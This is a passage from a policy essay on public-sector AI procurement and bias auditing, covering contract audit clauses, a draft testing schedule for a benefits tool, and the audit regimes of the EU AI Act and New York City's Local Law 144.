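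These are useful powers, but the contract also has to define what counts as a failure. The annex for accuracy levels contains only an instruction to describe them. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the article on accuracy "an empty shell" for this reason. Suppose an auditor finds that a tool wrongly flags one ethnic group 1.5 times as often as everyone else. The supplier promised "appropriate measures" against bias, so it can argue that its measures were appropriate. That would be much harder to argue if the contract set a limit on the difference in error rates between groups.

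The definition of a substantial modification leaves another gap because it covers only changes that the supplier did not foresee or plan in its original assessment and that affect compliance or the system's purpose. If the supplier planned to retrain the model every month, the retraining does not entitle the buyer to an extra audit, even if it changes who gets flagged. The supplier has to describe planned changes in its documents, but a description written before delivery cannot show their effect on different groups.

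The European audit article also appears to contain a drafting mistake. The supplier must fix defects by the buyer's deadline when it breaches "this article", which is about cooperating with audits. In Amsterdam's draft, the deadline applies to any breach of its terms. Under the European wording, a supplier that cooperated fully but delivered a discriminatory system could therefore dispute the deadline, although the separate duty to correct breaches would still apply. Buyers can fix this by copying Amsterdam's version.

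The Commission also publishes a light version for systems that are not high-risk. The comparison in the Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement* shows that this version has no audit article, so a council that starts from it needs to copy the article from the longer version.

### Other terms and guidance

Dutch public bodies have adapted both sets of terms. Gemeente Bergen op Zoom's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de inkoopvoorwaarden voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen* (2025) keeps most of Amsterdam's wording but also requires suppliers to tell the municipality about new techniques, variables, data sources or uses. This closes much of the gap for planned changes, although it does not require advance notice. The terms also let the municipality check that the supplier has fixed a defect.

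ProRail, the Dutch rail network manager, based its terms on the European clauses. Its *Aanvullende bepalingen voor de oplevering van een algoritmische toepassing* requires the supplier to explain how it measured accuracy, which subsets of the data it compared, and how uncertain it is that the system will perform as well on real cases. The supplier must also show how it looks for discriminatory bias. ProRail counts a significant fall in accuracy as an incident, along with harm to people's health or rights.

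The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI* gives English councils questions to ask but no standard clauses. The association wrote it with the equality and data protection regulators, among others. Its most useful advice for bias testing is to make the supplier report results separately by protected characteristic. In its example, 95 per cent of users are satisfied with a tool, but a breakdown shows that most of the dissatisfied users are Asian women over 75 in multigenerational households. A council would need to check how many such women used the tool before relying on that result.

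The guide also warns that a supplier may add AI to a product the council already uses. It suggests a clause that requires the supplier to announce any such upgrade, and break clauses that let the council end the contract if the system no longer works well. Each year, the council can repeat its original questions to the supplier and compare the answers.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memo known as M-25-22, sets rules for how US federal agencies buy AI. The rules apply to contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and to extensions of older contracts from that date. Where practicable, agencies should test a system before buying it, in conditions close to those of real use. Their purchasing procedures must also ensure that they can use whatever they need to monitor the system for as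 long as necessary.

That last rule could support bias testing long after the purchase, but an agency would still have to specify the tests. In its summary of the memo, the OECD highlights contract requirements on data use, ownership, dependence on one vendor, privacy and disclosure of AI. The memo does not bind the states and counties that run many American benefits and child protection systems. Local agencies can consult the vendor agreement of the GovAI Coalition, a network of mostly American local governments. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model clauses.

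### Which tests each level of access permits

"Audit access" can mean anything from a login to the source code, so a buyer should first decide which tests it needs.

| Access | Tests it permits | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only: the tester submits invented cases and sees the results | Paired tests that change one attribute | How often the system flags real people in each group |
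| Data and logs: scores, flags, staff decisions and outcomes for real cases | Selection rates, hit rates, false positive shares, calibration and the effect of overrides | How a new version would treat the same people |
| A test copy that can process past cases | Comparisons of versions and thresholds before a change goes live | Why the system treats groups differently |
| Model internals: inputs, code, settings and training data | Searches for proxies, and retraining with other inputs or another target | Error rates, unless the tester also has real outcomes |

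More technical access does not always give better evidence. A tester with the source code but no records of real cases cannot calculate a hit rate. In Amsterdam, journalists had the code and several versions of the model, but still needed city officials to run their tests on applicants' records. An auditor with only the logs could have calculated most of the same rates.

Access to a model's internals becomes important once a test has found a disparity that someone has to explain. In the American tax study, researchers could simulate audits with a different target only because they had the data to train new models. A contract could therefore provide for logs from the first day and for access to the internals whenever a test result exceeds an agreed limit.

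Outputs-only access is enough for the paired tests of care summaries but is less informative for a fraud model. If an invented claim from one district scores higher than an otherwise identical claim from another, the tester has found a possible proxy for ethnicity but does not know how many real claimants it affects.

### What the contract has to specify

The contract should first specify what the logs must record. Each entry should give the threshold in force and the software version, as well as the scores, decisions, overrides and outcomes that child protection agencies need to log. It also needs a permanent case number, because nobody can connect a score to its outcome without one. The European Commission requires logs that can help identify risks to people's rights, but a supplier could meet that requirement with a list of errors and crashes.

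The public body can use the same number to link scores to its separate file of protected characteristics without giving the supplier anyone's race or disability. Before the contract starts, it should establish its lawful basis for linking this data and assess the privacy risks. If it has no data on a characteristic, the contract should state who will collect or estimate that data.

The contract must give outside auditors the same access as the buyer's staff. Regulators have their own legal powers, but the supplier should also agree to cooperate with them. The buyer should be free to send regulators any result and to publish the rates for each group as well as the auditor's conclusions. Otherwise a supplier might accept a published statement that the system is "broadly fair" but object to publishing the numbers that support it.

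Subcontractors should have the same audit duties as the supplier. Essex Police bought its system from Digital Barriers, but Corsight made the software. If only the reseller has to answer the buyer's questions, it may not know the answers. The European audit article gives access to the supplier's staff and premises but does not mention subcontractors. A buyer should require the supplier to put the audit terms into its own contract with the software maker, and to prove before delivery that it has done so.

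The contract should set a deadline in working days, because a supplier that must answer "at first request" could still take months. It should also let the buyer suspend the system during an investigation, return to an earlier version, and end the contract without a penalty if the supplier does not fix a serious problem. Sanchez-Graells describes clauses from the Society for Computers & Law that include an off button and a duty to restore an earlier version. Most duties in those clauses depend on "Good Industry Practice", which is hard to apply to bias tests until the industry agrees on a standard for them.

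Finally, people may challenge decisions after the contract has ended. The European clauses require the supplier to hand over the logs when the contract ends. Amsterdam's draft goes further by requiring the supplier to make reasonable efforts to provide information afterwards, for a fee. Neither ensures that a working copy of the old system is kept. The contract could require the supplier to keep a working copy of each version, or store it with an independent custodian, for as long as people can bring claims.

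### A draft schedule for a benefits-checking tool

Suppose a council handles 80,000 benefit claims a year and buys a tool that flags about 10 per cent of them. Staff check every flagged claim and find an error in 30 per cent. One ethnic group makes 10,000 of the claims. The council could attach this schedule to the contract:

1. The supplier records the case number, date, software version, score, threshold and result for every claim. The council adds the staff decision, any reason for an override and the final outcome.
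2. The supplier delivers these records within ten working days after each quarter ends. The council's tester joins them to age, sex, ethnicity and disability in a file that the supplier never sees.
3. Each year, staff check 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged claims from the ethnic group and 1,000 from everyone else. These checks do not delay payment.
4. The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any update or change of threshold, together with a test copy. An urgent security fix can go live at once, but the council tests it within ten working days.
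5. The council publishes the results for each group, with confidence intervals, within two months of each test.
6. The same duties apply to every subcontractor that controls part of the system.

The tests and their limits would be:

| When | What the council compares | Minimum for each group | When it investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | False positive share and selection rate | 2,500 claims | Relative likelihood outside 0.80 to 1.25 |
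| Every year | Hit rate | 850 flagged claims | Relative likelihood outside 0.80 to 1.25 |
| Every year | False positive rate and miss rate | 1,000 random unflagged claims | Relative likelihood of a false positive outside 0.80 to 1.25 |
| Before each update | Selection rates of the old and new versions on the past year's claims | 2,500 claims | The new ratio is outside the limits, or at least 0.10 further from 1 than the old one |

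The council would also run the quarterly test early if it upheld a complaint of discrimination, if the rules of the benefit changed, or if the overall share of flagged claims rose or fell by a fifth. The last two may be signs of distribution shift, which could make an earlier test unreliable.

#### Why these sample sizes

In an average quarter, the council would have 2,500 claims from the ethnic group and 17,500 from everyone else. The tool flags 10 per cent of claims and 70 per cent of those flags are mistakes, so its false positive share is 7 per cent of all claims. If the true share were 8.75 per cent for the group and 7 per cent for everyone else, a ratio of 1.25, the quarterly test would have about an 83 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

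A smaller group would produce too many false alarms. With 500 claims in a quarter, chance would put the ratio outside the limits about one time in six even if the tool treated the groups equally. The council should therefore combine quarters until it has enough claims. For a group with 1,000 claims a year, that would take two and a half years, which is too long to wait. Paired tests with invented claims and a review of complaints could reveal some problems sooner.

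With 850 flagged claims in each group, an auditor has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 30 to 24 per cent. The ethnic group has about 1,000 flagged claims a year, so one year of data is enough.

The random checks require the most extra work, adding 2,000 checks to the 8,000 that the flags already cause, an increase of a quarter. If staff find errors in 3 per cent of the 1,000 unflagged claims they check for the group, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.9 to 4.1 per cent, so the tool's miss rate for the group could be between 37 and 55 per cent. The false positive rate would vary much less, from 7.35 to 7.50 per cent, ignoring the uncertainty in the flagged claims. Nearly all unflagged claims are correct, so a few more or fewer errors hardly change the number of honest claimants. A council that cares mainly about false accusations could therefore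 check fewer unflagged claims.

#### What happens after a trigger

Suppose that in one quarter the tool wrongly flags 225 of the 2,500 claims from the ethnic group (9 per cent) and 1,225 of the 17,500 other claims (7 per cent). The ratio is 1.29, with an interval from 1.12 to 1.47. Because the ratio is over the limit of 1.25, the supplier has 30 days to help the council find the cause, and must give the auditor access to the model internals on request. The tool can stay in use because the true ratio may be below the limit.

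If the tool wrongly flagged 275 of the group's claims, the ratio would be 1.57 and the interval 1.39 to 1.78. The whole interval is above the limit, so the council would suspend the tool until the supplier had corrected it and a new test had confirmed the correction. Meanwhile, staff could choose claims at random or the council could return to its caseworkers' selections, though Amsterdam's tests of its caseworkers suggest that the council should test those selections for bias too.

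Under the schedule, any disparity is a reason to investigate, but only a large and well-established disparity is a reason to suspend. Not every disparity is a breach of contract, because the measures generally cannot all be equal when base rates differ, and the supplier probably could not deliver parity on every one. The supplier would breach the contract if it withheld records, released an update without notice or failed to correct a problem that the investigation traced to its system. If the council's own staff caused the disparity, the council would have to correct it.

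### Objections from suppliers and buyers

Suppliers often regard source code and training data as trade secrets, and a competitor could benefit from seeing them. The council in the example could run all its routine tests without either. When an investigation needs them, Amsterdam's arrangement with an independent auditor protects the supplier reasonably well. ProRail treats the system's data, settings and outputs as confidential but keeps the right to publish an audit's conclusions.

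A supplier may ask an English council to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The Local Government Association says a council cannot sign away its duties under freedom of information law, although exemptions for commercial interests and information given in confidence may apply. It advises councils to tell bidders this at the start. A clause that permits the council to publish test results for each group would prevent much of the later argument about disclosure.

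Security is a better reason for secrecy in fraud detection. Someone who obtained a test copy could try out false claims until one passed, and the file that links claims to ethnicity and disability would be valuable to a thief. Both risks are smaller if auditors work on the council's computers or in a room the supplier controls, and take away only totals. These risks justify restrictions on copying the system but not withholding the totals, because a fraudster learns little from knowing that a tool wrongly flags 9 per cent of one group and 7 per cent of the others.

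Audits also cost money. Under the European clauses, the buyer pays the supplier for its time if the audit finds no breach, so a council with a small budget may hesitate to use its right to audit. Amsterdam's draft is more favourable to the buyer, because the supplier must provide the procedural and technical information free of charge and can bill only for other work. A council could ask bidders to include the quarterly records and one test of each update in their price. The price would probably be higher, but the council would know the cost and what it covers before choosing a supplier.

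Small suppliers may find the full European clauses hard to meet. The quality management system has twelve required parts, and a firm with five employees may have nobody to write them up. The Local Government Association wants contract clauses to be proportionate, which could mean dropping some paperwork but keeping the logs. Councils that buy the same product could also share a single audit, but each council would still have to examine its own results, since applicants and the staff who check claims differ between councils.

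The objection that I find hardest to dismiss on behalf of buyers is weak bargaining power.

Sanchez-Graells argues that the blank annexes make inexperienced public buyers "rule-takers", because they will either adopt an industry standard or let the bidders propose the requirements. On this view, buyers skilled enough to fill in the annexes well hardly need the model clauses. The argument is convincing about accuracy levels but less convincing about audits, because the clauses already provide a yearly inspection, a deadline for repairs and a right to publish, which a small council would struggle to negotiate from scratch.

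A council has most influence before it chooses a supplier. If the invitation to tender includes the audit terms, every bidder has to accept them or explain why not, and none gains an advantage by refusing later. Joint purchasing would also help. Sanchez-Graells wants an independent authority to approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards they rely on. Such an authority could test a product once for many buyers, but each buyer's live results would still need testing.

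General-purpose language models are the most difficult case. A council that buys a note-taking tool usually has no contract with the company that made the underlying model, and the toolmaker may have accepted that company's standard terms. The toolmaker cannot promise access to training data it has never seen, but it can promise to name the model version, keep logs, announce changes and allow paired tests. The European clauses also require it to describe any ready-made model it uses and the licence that applies. The council needs the right to stop using the tool if the model company replaces the model without warning. M-25-22 covers software that an agency uses mainly for its AI, but not common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors.

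### What buyers obtain in practice

Public tender documents show that the model terms are in use. Bergen op Zoom's terms are marked as final, and ProRail annexed its version to a tender. The 2023 edition of the standard IT purchasing terms for Dutch municipalities also added articles on buying algorithms, according to Gemeente Zwolle (2024). These documents show what buyers asked for, but not whether the winning bidder negotiated changes, whether the buyer ever carried out an audit, or whether a disparity became smaller as a result.

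Audit rights are of little use to a council with nobody who can analyse the logs, and evidence from Britain suggests that many councils are not ready to use them. The Local Government Association, citing its own survey and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Spending Wisely* report, says that purchasing staff need more help to question AI companies, understand equality risks and write clauses for tracking a product's effects.

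For *Code & conduct*, Groves (2024) interviewed people with experience of bias audits of hiring software in New York, who routinely named access to data as their greatest obstacle. Groves also warns that developers do not necessarily act on an audit's results. These audits involved private employers, not public buyers, and a council that keeps its own records may get data more easily. But the finding still supports specifying the records and the consequences in advance, instead of relying on a general promise to cooperate.

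Comparing similar purchases with and without detailed audit terms would provide better evidence. Researchers could request the signed contracts and audit reports under freedom of information law, then record how many audits took place, how long suppliers took to provide data, and what changed afterwards. They could also compare bids to see whether strict terms raised prices or deterred small suppliers.

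## Access to test given by law: the EU AI Act and New York City's audit rule

A contract gives audit rights only to the parties who sign it. An equality regulator or a claimant flagged by the system cannot use a council's contractual right to see a supplier's logs. Legislation can give outsiders such rights, and it can also cover systems that public bodies build themselves, as Amsterdam did. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must test and document high-risk systems, and certain authorities can demand the results. New York City's Local Law 144 instead requires employers to have their hiring tools independently audited every year and to publish a summary.

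### Which public systems are high-risk

The AI Act's annex of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits and services, withdrawing or reclaiming those benefits, recognising faces at a distance, assessing the risk that someone will reoffend, and hiring. It has no category for tax. The Act's preamble also excludes systems for tax authorities' administrative work from law enforcement, so a European version of the American audit software might not be high-risk.

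A system on the list is exempt if it only does a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, such as a benefits fraud score. A tool that summarises care notes is harder to classify. Its supplier could argue that a summary only prepares for a social worker's decision, even though a diagnosis missing from the summary may affect that decision. The supplier would still have to record its reasoning and register the system. The European Commission issued draft guidelines on classification around the time the Act was amended in July 2026, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

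### What suppliers and public bodies must do

The Act calls the developer or supplier of a system the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Amsterdam would have been both. These are the duties that matter most for bias testing:

| Duty | Who has it | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the data for bias that could lead to discrimination, and reduce it | Provider | The provider chooses the measures and the acceptable gap |
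| Record the system's operation in automatic logs | Provider builds them; both keep those they control | The minimum period is six months, and an appeal may take longer |
| Monitor the system in use | Both | The provider may depend on the public body for outcomes |
| Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use | Public body | The assessment must name the groups at risk but need not measure error rates |

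The Act requires face recognition logs to include the pictures that led to a match, but not a record of the searches or passers-by that produced no match. South Wales Police's data had the same gap in the Bridges case.

Under the EU AI Act, a public body that has reason to think a system endangers people's rights must suspend it and inform the provider and the national regulator. British police had no duty this strong when they learned of the bias in their database software. But the Act sets no threshold for how large a disparity must be to count as such a risk.

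In most cases, providers judge for themselves whether their high-risk systems comply with the EU AI Act. Biometric systems are the only kind on the high-risk list that may need an outside assessor. Mittelstadt considers self-assessment weaker than assessment by an outsider, and therefore thinks it important that equality bodies use their right to see the evidence.

### How an equality body could test a benefits system

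Article 77 gives access to public authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, if their government has named them for this purpose. Ireland named nine. These authorities can obtain any documentation the Act requires if they need it for their work. If the documents are not enough to establish whether discrimination has occurred, they can ask for a test of the system.

Suppose people of Turkish origin complain to an equality body that a city's fraud model keeps selecting them for investigation. The equality body asks for the technical documentation, the fundamental rights assessment and the monitoring results. The technical documentation must include the system's accuracy for the groups on whom the city will use it. In this case, it gives error rates by sex and age but not by ethnic origin.

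The equality body then sends a reasoned request for testing to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The regulator must organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. Using a year of the city's records, the testers find:

| | Turkish origin | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 180 | 900 |
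| False positive share | 9% | 5% |

The relative likelihood is 1.8, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.54 to 2.10. The equality body could use this as evidence of indirect discrimination, and the city would have to justify the disparity. To look for the cause, the regulator can examine the training data and, if other methods have failed, the source code. It can order the provider to correct or withdraw the system. It can also require changes to a system that meets all the Act's technical requirements but still endangers people's rights. Providers face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides how far fines apply to its own public authorities.

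The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the AI Act, changed the first step. An equality body could previously demand the documents directly from the provider or the city. Now it must ask the market surveillance authority, which obtains them if it does not already have them. The authority must act "without undue delay" but has no deadline in days, so an understaffed authority could delay an investigation. The equality body now gets the material in machine-readable form, and it keeps any power under other laws to demand information directly.

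Outside researchers and journalists get no such access. They would still need a records request and a cooperative city to run a test like the one in Amsterdam.

### Using sensitive data to detect bias

The test in the example needs data on ethnic origin. European data protection law treats this as a special category, as it does data on health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, so a city can test for disparities by these characteristics under the ordinary data protection rules.

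The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to public bodies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI. This is an important change, because a public body often has the records of real decisions that its supplier lacks. The processing must be strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

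1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not do the job.
2. There are technical limits on reuse, and the data have up-to-date security and privacy protection, including pseudonyms in place of names.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
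6. Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have worked.

A test of live decisions should meet the first condition without much difficulty, because testers cannot use invented applicants to measure how many real people a model wrongly flags.

The fourth condition is a bigger obstacle to an independent audit. Read strictly, it would stop the city from giving the equality body or an outside researcher a file that lists applicants' ethnic origin. The city could instead run the outsiders' tests itself and send them the totals, as Amsterdam did for journalists.

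Deletion can also conflict with continued monitoring. If a city corrected an ethnic disparity before launch and immediately deleted the data, it could not check whether the disparity returned or reversed in live use. The city would have a good argument for keeping the data until live results confirmed the correction. Once it deleted the data, it might have to collect them again for each new test.

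Article 4a permits this testing but does not require it. A public body that does not want to know the results can still choose not to collect the data, unless another law requires it to investigate.

### Postponed dates and late standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex, which include benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

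The Act's first bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and Article 4a has applied since the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. Duties to tell people about some uses of AI have applied since 2 August, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 77, but that article covers documents that the Act requires, and most of those will not have to exist until the high-risk duties apply. Until then, an equality body has to rely mainly on discrimination and data protection law.

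A high-risk system already in use before December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The French family benefits agency began using its new model in January 2026, so it could have more than three and a half years before these duties apply. It is unclear whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change, and providers have an obvious reason to say it does not.

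The European Union said the delay was needed because both the technical standards and the national authorities were late. In May 2023 the Commission had asked the European standards bodies for standards in ten areas, including data quality, record keeping and accuracy. Following them will be voluntary, but providers that do will be legally presumed to comply. The standards will also largely determine what the technical documentation contains, and so what an equality body can learn from it.

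Mittelstadt points out that manufacturers have the main role in writing such standards, while civil society groups usually take part only as observers. In 2024 it was unclear whether equality bodies would have to pay to read the standards.

### New York City's yearly audits

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers and city agencies that use automated tools to hire or promote people. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

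New York City's law applies only if the employer relies entirely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer can therefore avoid an audit by deciding that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several. Allegheny County's child protection tool would probably fall outside a similar rule, because staff can overrule its score.

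The audit must report an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio is 1 for men and 0.8 for women. Selection benefits the candidate here, so a low ratio is the warning sign. The audit must cover sex, race and combinations of the two, which neither DWP nor Amsterdam tested, but it does not have to cover age or disability.

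If a tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. This may not match how employers use the tool. Suppose the scores of two equally large groups follow bell curves with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54 per cent of one group and 46 per cent of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. An employer that interviews only the top 5 per cent overall would select about 6 per cent of the first group and 4 per cent of the second, a ratio of 0.66.

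### How few employers published audits

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that, of 391 employers checked, 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the notices required by New York City's rule. Outsiders cannot tell which of the other employers use a tool that the rule covers, so the missing posts do not prove that those employers broke the law.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for audits until November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection and employers put the reports on different parts of their websites. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024.

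In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study of published reports, in which 96 per cent of ratios were above 0.8. If each ratio had a 4 per cent chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 20 independent ratios would have a 56 per cent chance of containing at least one ratio below that threshold.

The quality of the data is a more serious problem. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, even if little or none of the data is its own. Pooling can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 40 per cent of white applicants for each of two jobs, but 20 per cent of Black applicants for one and 60 per cent for the other. If each job has the same number of applicants from each group, the pooled rate is 40 per cent for both groups. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean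 it's fair*, reports that Stanford researchers found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

If there is too little real data, auditors can use test data. One audit in Gerchick and colleagues' collection used randomly generated applicant scores, which provide no information about the tool.

In 83 per cent of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. If a tool selects s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x other applicants did not state their group, the true selection rate lies between

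s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

If 40 of a group's 100 known applicants were selected and another 50 applicants have no group recorded, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 27 to 60 per cent. If the most selected group has a rate of 50 per cent, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.53. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits and found that 70 per cent of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. For this worst case, they assumed that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

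### Weak enforcement

The fine for breaking the law is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. The city can charge the fine for each day of a violation. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case in which the city had taken action.

In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published a review that called the first two years of enforcement of New York City's audit rule "ineffective", as DLA Piper reports. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The department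 had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department agreed to most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published by a firm that carries out these audits. The department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and a new research and analytics division, and it lists algorithmic decisions among its priorities (WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026)). These changes address the shortage of expertise but do not change which tools the law covers.

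### The two laws compared

| | EU AI Act | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Usually the provider; a regulator can organise a further test | An independent auditor whom the employer or vendor chooses and pays |
| Who holds the data | The provider and the public body | The employer or vendor |
| Who can see more | Regulators and named rights authorities | The auditor, as far as the client allows |
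| What the public sees | A register entry, but not the test results | Selection rates and impact ratios |
| What follows a bad result | A regulator can order correction or withdrawal | Nothing under this law |

New York's auditors have to be independent, but they depend on their clients for data and income. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which that auditor had failed one. Still, over half of the published audits contained at least one ratio that looked unfavourable.

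The European design is better suited to investigating a particular complaint, because the regulator can obtain the real records and act on the result. Its weakness is that a disparity may remain unknown outside the provider and the public body unless an authority asks. The two approaches could be combined by having public bodies publish rates for each group every year in a central register and letting an equality body order a detailed test where the figures looked wrong.

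### Should the law set a numerical limit?

Neither law sets a maximum disparity. New York City requires audits to calculate the impact ratio but doesn't require it to meet any particular value. The AI Act requires providers to test against measures and limits that they choose in advance.

A fixed limit would be easier to enforce. An employer would know what it had to achieve, an auditor could not decide after seeing the results that a gap was acceptable, and a regulator with few staff could quickly identify the worst cases. Local Law 144 sets no limit, so a New York employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and comply with the law.

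But a limit on one measure may make another worse, as the COMPAS dispute showed. A limit also gives companies a reason to choose favourable data. Gerchick and colleagues cite a warning about "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select the data or model that gives the best result. An employer with a ratio of 0.78 might reach 0.81 by pooling its data with another company's.

Small samples also make a strict limit unfair. Suppose a tool is equally likely to select anyone in two groups of 100, and selects 10 per cent on average. Chance alone will put the impact ratio below 0.8 more than half the time. But a very large employer could pass with a real and persistent ratio of 0.82. European courts have not settled on a single percentage in discrimination cases either.

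These objections are convincing against a limit that determines whether a system is lawful, but less so against one that only triggers an investigation, as in the draft contract schedule. A law could specify the measure and the minimum sample for each kind of system. If a ratio fell outside the limits, the public body would have to explain the disparity and a regulator would have to check the explanation.
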